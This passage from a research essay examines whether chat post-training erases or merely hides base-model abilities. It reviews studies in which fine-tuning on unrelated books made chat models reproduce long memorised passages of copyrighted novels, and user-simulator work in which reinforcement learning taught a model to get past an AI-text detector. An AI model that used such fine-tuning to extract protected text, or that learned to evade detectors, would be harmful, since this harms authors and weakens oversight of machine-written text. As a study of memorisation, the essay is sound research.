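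That the model changed so easily also fits Ji and colleagues' claim that models tend to drift back towards their pretrained behaviour. But nearly any theory predicts that training a model on web pages will make its writing more like them.

### Remembered books

Morris's most interesting result for the suppression hypothesis is that, in short tests, the retrained model reproduced passages from three of the six books he tried, according to VentureBeat. A network can't reconstruct a long passage of a book from general knowledge, so if the passages weren't in the 20,000 documents, the model must have kept them from before the retraining.

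Six passages is a small test, and what the result of three out of six means depends on whether the passages appeared in the FineWeb sample and whether the original gpt-oss-20b could already recite them. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing controls, but for other models and a different kind of training.

They divided books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one in about half as many words. They then fine-tuned three chat models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, to expand the summaries back into the original text. They tested the models on summaries of books not in the fine-tuning data, and sampled 100 attempts at each excerpt.

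The main measure is coverage, the percentage of a book's words that the model reproduces, in at least one attempt, as part of a run of five or more words. It excludes wording that also appears in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4 per cent and never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After training only on novels by Haruki Murakami, the three models averaged 48.5 per cent on 51 books by 32 other authors. The longest passage they reproduced was over 460 words. Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave similar results, so the effect is not specific to Murakami.

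Llama 3.1 405B allows a comparison between base and chat versions that gpt-oss does not. The base version reached 92.0 per cent coverage and the chat version 10.5 to 24.5 per cent. Fine-tuning the chat version on Murakami raised its coverage to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. Recall of two French novels also returned, though the fine-tuning text was all in English. On this measure, post-training hid most of the text, and fine-tuning on other books brought much of it back. Fine-tuning the base version in the same way would help show whether the remaining gap is lasting damage from post-training.

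Liu and colleagues also varied the training text, testing the models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, worked about as well as training on Murakami's. Training on machine-written stories increased coverage much less and led to few long passages. The task was the same each time, so learning to expand summaries can't explain the whole effect. They suggest that the difference comes from overlap with the pretraining data. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in that data, and practising recalling one memorized book may make others easier to recall.

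### How long a match has to be

A. Feder Cooper, who studies memorisation in language models, argues that the coverage figures are invalid. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), he accepts that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text. Earlier experiments had recovered parts of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT this way. But he objects that five-word matches are too short. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can easily be coincidences.

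The summaries make such coincidences more likely. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "That night she walked down to the harbour to pray", and the summary mentions a woman who goes to the harbour at night and prays there. A competent writer might produce "she walked down to the harbour" without having read the book. The filter wouldn't remove this match, because the summary doesn't contain those words in that order. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper found coverage of 20 to 51 per cent but no passage longer than 20 words from the excerpt that the summary described.

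Cooper also criticised the paper for not reporting how long the matches were. Liu and colleagues give this breakdown in a version that differs from the one he reviewed:

| Length of matching run | Share of matched words, trained on Murakami | Share of matched words, trained on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
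| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Average recall is therefore small by a strict standard. Reproduced runs of 50 words or more account for only about 3 per cent of a typical book in the Murakami experiment, compared with the headline figure of 48.5 per cent. Recall is much higher for a few famous books. GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44 per cent of *The Hunger Games* in runs that long.

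That version also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. When Liu and colleagues compared the models' attempts at one book with an unrelated book, coverage averaged 11.1 per cent. This figure accounts for common phrases but not for clues in the summaries, because they described a different book from the one used for comparison. As a better control, Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

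Another check found that how much a summary overlaps with its source is almost unrelated to the length of the best matching passage, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.09. This makes it unlikely that the summaries explain the long passages, but it doesn't show where the thousands of short ones come from.

The comparison between Woolf and machine-written stories has a similar weakness. As Cooper points out, training on real literary prose might make a model better at turning a summary into the kind of wording that novels use, which would raise coverage without any recall. New literary fiction that the models couldn't have seen in pretraining would be a better comparison. The machine-written stories also had some effect. On *The Handmaid's Tale*, they raised GPT-4o's coverage from 6.3 to 19.4 per cent, and a DeepSeek model fine-tuned on them produced a 90-word passage.

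These objections make Llama's percentages hard to interpret, since fine-tuning may have improved its use of the summaries as well as its recall of the books. The longest passages are still evidence of recall. After training on Joan Didion's other books, DeepSeek reproduced more than 400 words of *Slouching Towards Bethlehem* almost exactly. A summary can't supply that much exact wording, and Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine. So at least some detailed text from pretraining survives post-training, and a chat model can reproduce it after training on other text.

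### From stored sentences to voices

This is some of the strongest evidence for suppression, because the fine-tuning data didn't contain what came back. It would be odd for post-training to preserve the exact wording of a page of Didion while erasing everything the network had learned about how other people write. But reciting a writer's work is a different ability from writing like them. The "Jabberwocky" sample required both, because the model had to reproduce the first few lines from memory and invent the rest.

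Liu and colleagues found that coverage was strongly related to how many ratings a book had on the book-rating site Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.70). Famous books appear many times in pretraining data, in whole or in part, so their sentences may be unusually hard to erase. But most of the people a base model can imitate never wrote a bestseller. The temperance campaigner of the 1890s might have left a few letters in an archive, and a base model would have to build her voice from scattered examples of people like her. Post-training could damage that ability without affecting the model's memory of *Coraline*.

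Reciting a famous passage is also easier to sustain than writing in a character's voice. Once a model has started the passage, each word makes the next almost certain, but in a new letter from the campaigner, the assistant's habits can reappear in any sentence.

Reciting can narrow what a model writes. In GPT-4o, 40 per cent of the matching passages longer than 20 words came from a different excerpt than the one the summary described. With Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 prompts led to the same excerpt. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models store text by association of meaning. These results also mean that a model can score high for recall while repeatedly returning to the same passage.

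Two of the original GPT-4o's answers suggest that the assistant's style can override a requested voice. The prompts named the author and asked for their style, but in both answers GPT-4o followed the plot and missed the voice. Sally Rooney's scene is mostly plain dialogue, but GPT-4o described the characters' conversation as "a dance of words concealing more than they revealed". Its version of *Coraline* opened "In a world where shadows play tricks on the mind".

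Fine-tuning can change this, though it is harder to tell what was recovered when the training data includes the author's own work. After training on 1,346 excerpts from Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's other books, GPT-4o wrote a dinner-party scene from *Americanah* with its own dialogue, then reproduced about 200 words of the real text. The invented dialogue is more relevant to voice than the copied speech, but the model could have learned to imitate Adichie from the excerpts.

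The models trained only on Murakami would make a better test. When they write as Atwood or Rushdie, some of the text is new, and coverage doesn't measure it. Readers or an authorship classifier could judge whether the new text sounds more like the requested author than the original chat model's attempts do. With Llama, they could also compare it with new writing by the base model, which would show how much of each author's voice had returned along with the remembered sentences.

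## Training a user simulator from base weights and from chat weights

Without the base version of gpt-oss-20b, Morris couldn't test whether the same retraining would have taken a base model further. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Flipping the Dialogue*, using two Llama models and a different task, writing the human's side of a conversation with an assistant. They trained each model once from its base weights and once from its chat weights. Training made the chat models far better at simulating users than prompting did, but they still sounded less human than the models trained from base weights. About a million training examples therefore didn't remove every effect of assistant training. It is harder to say whether the remaining effect was a lost ability or a persistent habit.

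### Turning the conversation around

Naous and colleagues trained the model to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's replies, which are the normal training target. The prompt states in general terms what the user wants, such as recommendations for places to see in Algeria. GPT-4o wrote these statements from the full conversations and left out the details, so the simulator has to produce its own wording.

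A conversation with two human messages gives three training examples. In the first, the input is only the user's goal, and the model learns to write the opening message. In the second, the input also includes the first exchange, and the model learns to write the follow-up. In the third, the input includes the whole conversation, and the model learns to output a special token that ends it.

The conversations come from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. Naous and colleagues removed near-duplicates, including tens of thousands of conversations built on a single prompt template, and set some users aside for testing. That left 343,951 training conversations, which yielded 1,047,930 examples. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B, and named the versions trained from base weights UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b.

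The main measure is perplexity on the messages that people wrote. The comparison of starting points uses PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, so a simulator couldn't do well just by learning the quirks of WildChat.

### What the starting point changes

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter models. The prompted model is the original chat model, instructed to act like a user, for example by spreading information over several messages and making occasional typos.

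| | Chat model, prompted | Trained from chat weights | Trained from base weights | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on human messages (lower is better) | 36.29 | 27.25 | 7.42 | – |
| Variety of words in opening messages | 81.31 | 89.04 | 94.55 | 94.01 |
| Words shared with the stated goal (lower is better) | 23.95% | 8.88% | 2.69% | 1.68% |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did | 3.51 | 56.96 | 63.54 | – |
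| Rating as human-written | 0.20 | 56.54 | 80.21 | 90.15 |
| Keeping to the user's role | 63.25% | 95.45% | 93.95% | – |
| Keeping to the user's goal | 78.05% | 97.75% | 94.65% | – |

(Naous and colleagues don't say whether the simulators trained from chat weights saw the user's goal in the perplexity test. The figures fit their reported ranking only if they did.)

Starting from base weights helped most with wording. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, rated real users' messages 90 out of 100 for being human-written. The simulator trained from base weights scored fairly close to that, but the one trained from chat weights scored far lower. The simulator trained from chat weights also copied more words from its goal instead of rephrasing the goal and revealing it over several messages. Kang and colleagues saw similar copying when they prompted chat models to act as users.

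Simulators trained from base and chat weights stayed in their role about equally well. Naous and colleagues tested this by having the simulated user ask a multiple-choice question and the assistant reply that it didn't know and would like the user to answer. A simulator failed if it answered, as an assistant would. Simulators trained from chat weights were slightly better at keeping to their goal when the assistant suggested talking about something else, perhaps because the original chat model had already learned to follow instructions. The 1-billion-parameter models show much the same pattern, with human-written ratings of 54 from chat weights and 79 from base weights.

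UserLM-8b's variety score is almost the same as that of people, while prompted GPT-4o scored only 74.42. The score compares pairs of opening messages and is higher when they share fewer words. But the messages concern different tasks, so the score mainly measures whether a simulator reuses phrases across tasks.

A later test is more informative, because each simulator ran the same conversation ten times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the wording of UserLM-8b's conversations differed by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.40 for GPT-4o. Some of that variety may come from filters that Naous and colleagues added. Although UserLM-8b was trained from base weights, it often began its messages with "I", "You" or "Here", so they blocked those openings and discarded verbatim repetitions.

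### Explaining the gap

Naous and colleagues suggest that chat models start further from the way real users write because much of their post-training data is synthetic, while base models have learned from mostly human-written text. On this account, training ends before the simulator built from chat weights has fully learned to write like real users. This explanation would be compatible with suppression.

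Their own measurements don't straightforwardly support this. Before the training, the chat models predicted the human messages in PRISM better than the base models did. Perplexity was 36.29 for the 8-billion-parameter chat model and 40.86 for its base model, and the gap was wider at 1 billion parameters (20.80 against 53.54). Kang and colleagues found the opposite with plain transcripts. The base models may have started poorly here because the conversation format was unfamiliar, and they could have learned it quickly. If so, perplexity before training is a poor guide to how much training a model needs.

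The gap could instead come from the chat model's confidence. Suppose a base model gives a user's misspelling a probability of 10 per cent and the chat model gives it 0.01 per cent. Each training example raises the misspelling's score in proportion to 1 minus that probability, which is nearly the same for both models (0.9 and 0.9999). But the chat model must raise the odds about 1,100-fold to reach the base model's starting point. After the same number of steps, it could still be behind even if it had lost nothing from the base model.

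Damage to the network's knowledge of how people write would also explain the gap. If post-training had caused such damage, a simulator trained from chat weights would have to relearn this knowledge from the WildChat conversations, while one trained from base weights could draw on all of pretraining. This would matter particularly on PRISM, whose users differ from WildChat's. But the weaknesses that remained after training look more like the assistant's habits than missing knowledge. Such a loss wouldn't obviously make a model copy its instructions, unless it copies because it can no longer predict how a person would phrase the request.

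How much training achieved also depends on the measure. On variety, copying, ending conversations and sounding human, training from the chat weights closed 58 to 89 per cent of the gap between the prompted 8-billion-parameter chat model and UserLM-8b. On log perplexity, it closed only 18 per cent. A simulator can write plausible messages most of the time and still give almost no probability to some of the words people use, as with the chat models in Sorensen and colleagues' survey tests.

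Sorensen and colleagues' retraining is also the best reason to be cautious about the size of the perplexity gap. Their models trained from chat weights ended with only about 5 per cent more loss on free text than those trained from base weights. In Naous and colleagues' experiment, the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was 65 per cent higher. The tasks and data were different, but a discrepancy this large could also mean that the training setup suited the chat weights badly. Naous and colleagues report only one set of training settings, and the best learning rate for a base model may not suit a chat model.

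Synthetic data is compatible with the other two explanations, since it could make a chat model overconfident, damage its knowledge or do both. To test whether it causes the handicap, one could repeat the experiment with two chat models that differ only in whether people or language models wrote their post-training answers. One could also use the published Olmo 3 checkpoints to find the stage of post-training at which the handicap appears.

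### What longer training would show

With results from only one amount of training, we can't tell whether the simulator trained from chat weights was still catching up to the one trained from base weights. If more training on new conversations closed the gap, the chat weights would just have started further from a good user simulator. If the chat version's scores levelled off below the base version's, even with training settings chosen for the chat weights, that would be good evidence that chat training did lasting damage.

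It also matters how much more training a simulator needs if it starts from chat weights. The simulator trained from chat weights had a human-written rating of 57 after the full training. A simulator trained from base weights might reach 57 after 5,000 conversations or after 200,000. If it took only 5,000, nearly all the chat model's training would have gone into undoing the effects of post-training, whereas 200,000 would mean the handicap was modest. Saving and testing checkpoints during both runs would be enough to find out how many it takes.

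Even if the simulator trained from chat weights caught up with the one trained from base weights, that wouldn't prove that the base model's characters had survived post-training, since the conversations could have taught them again. A better test would hold back one kind of user, much as Morris could have held back sermons. WildChat records users' countries, so one could leave out users from India, train a simulator from each set of weights, and compare the two on the Indian users' messages. If the simulator trained from chat weights matched the other on the kinds of users it had trained on but did worse on Indian users, post-training would probably have destroyed some of what pretraining had taught about them or made it harder to access.

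Even that would test a fairly narrow range of characters. Naous and colleagues trained their simulators to represent users in general and left particular groups to later work. A simulator could sound human in every conversation but always write like the same hurried person who doesn't use capital letters.

### Better assistants and later simulators

Naous and colleagues also report that better assistants make worse simulators, but their results are mixed, and it is safer to say that a better assistant isn't reliably a better simulator. Prompted GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the smaller GPT-4o mini, and the larger Llama chat model had higher perplexity on human messages than the smaller one. But GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini on three of the six behavioural measures, including variety and sounding human.

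Later work mostly agrees with the weaker claim. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants by having them talk to simulated users. A larger simulator produced a better assistant when the simulator was a chat model fine-tuned on WildChat, but not when it was a prompted chat model. In a study, 283 participants preferred the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator to the original assistant 58 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the one trained with a prompted simulator.

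Suh and colleagues' simulators all start from chat weights, so their results show that such a simulator can be useful, but not how much better one trained from base weights would have been. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) compares simulators trained from the base versions of Gemma 3 with prompted chat versions. At 27 billion parameters, perplexity on human messages was 3.30 for the base model after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.26 for the prompted chat model. That difference combines the effect of the starting weights with the effect of the training.

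*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result from chat weights. The researchers started from the chat version of Qwen3 8B and gave it examples of a particular person's earlier messages. After supervised fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning to reward replies that a judge model mistook for that person's. Human judges then saw the person's history and tried to pick the real reply from two. They picked the simulator's reply 57 per cent of the time in chats with assistants and 50 per cent of the time on Reddit. Post-training evidently doesn't stop a chat model from learning to write single replies that pass for a given stranger's. However, the judges had only a sample of the person's writing, and there was no version trained from base weights for comparison.

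The direct successor to UserLM-8b also starts from chat weights. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on WildChat and then used reinforcement learning to make it cover the user's goals and sound natural. They call the result UserLM-2.0. They don't compare it with a version trained from base weights, although two of them had worked on the original study. But they did test it alongside earlier simulators:

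| | Starting weights | Pangram's human-written rating | Rating by a detector trained on that simulator | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | chat, no further training | 8.3 | 0.3 | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | base | 40.2 | 12.7 | 13.0% |
| Suh and colleagues' 14B simulator | chat | 32.0 | 10.7 | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | chat | 50.7 | 25.3 | 27.8% |
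| UserLM-2.0 | chat | 59.2 | 9.4 | 46.2% |
| Real users | – | 85.1 | 96.4 | 80.2% |

A valid conversation covers at least 80 per cent of the user's goals, ends properly, avoids a few basic errors and is rated as probably real by at least one of three detectors.

The new simulator started from chat weights, yet it sounded more human than UserLM-8b even before reinforcement learning. This doesn't overturn the original comparison, because Gul and colleagues also used a newer Llama and a later, more carefully filtered version of WildChat, and took their test conversations from that version. But it suggests that other improvements can outweigh the handicap of starting from chat weights. Repeating their supervised training from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B would show how large that handicap is with the better data.

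Reinforcement learning made UserLM-2.0 much better at covering the user's goals and raised its Pangram rating. But its conversations became easier to recognise for a detector trained specifically on them, and its rating from that detector fell from 25.3 to 9.4. The simulator may have learned to avoid the usual signs of AI writing while developing a recognisable style of its own.
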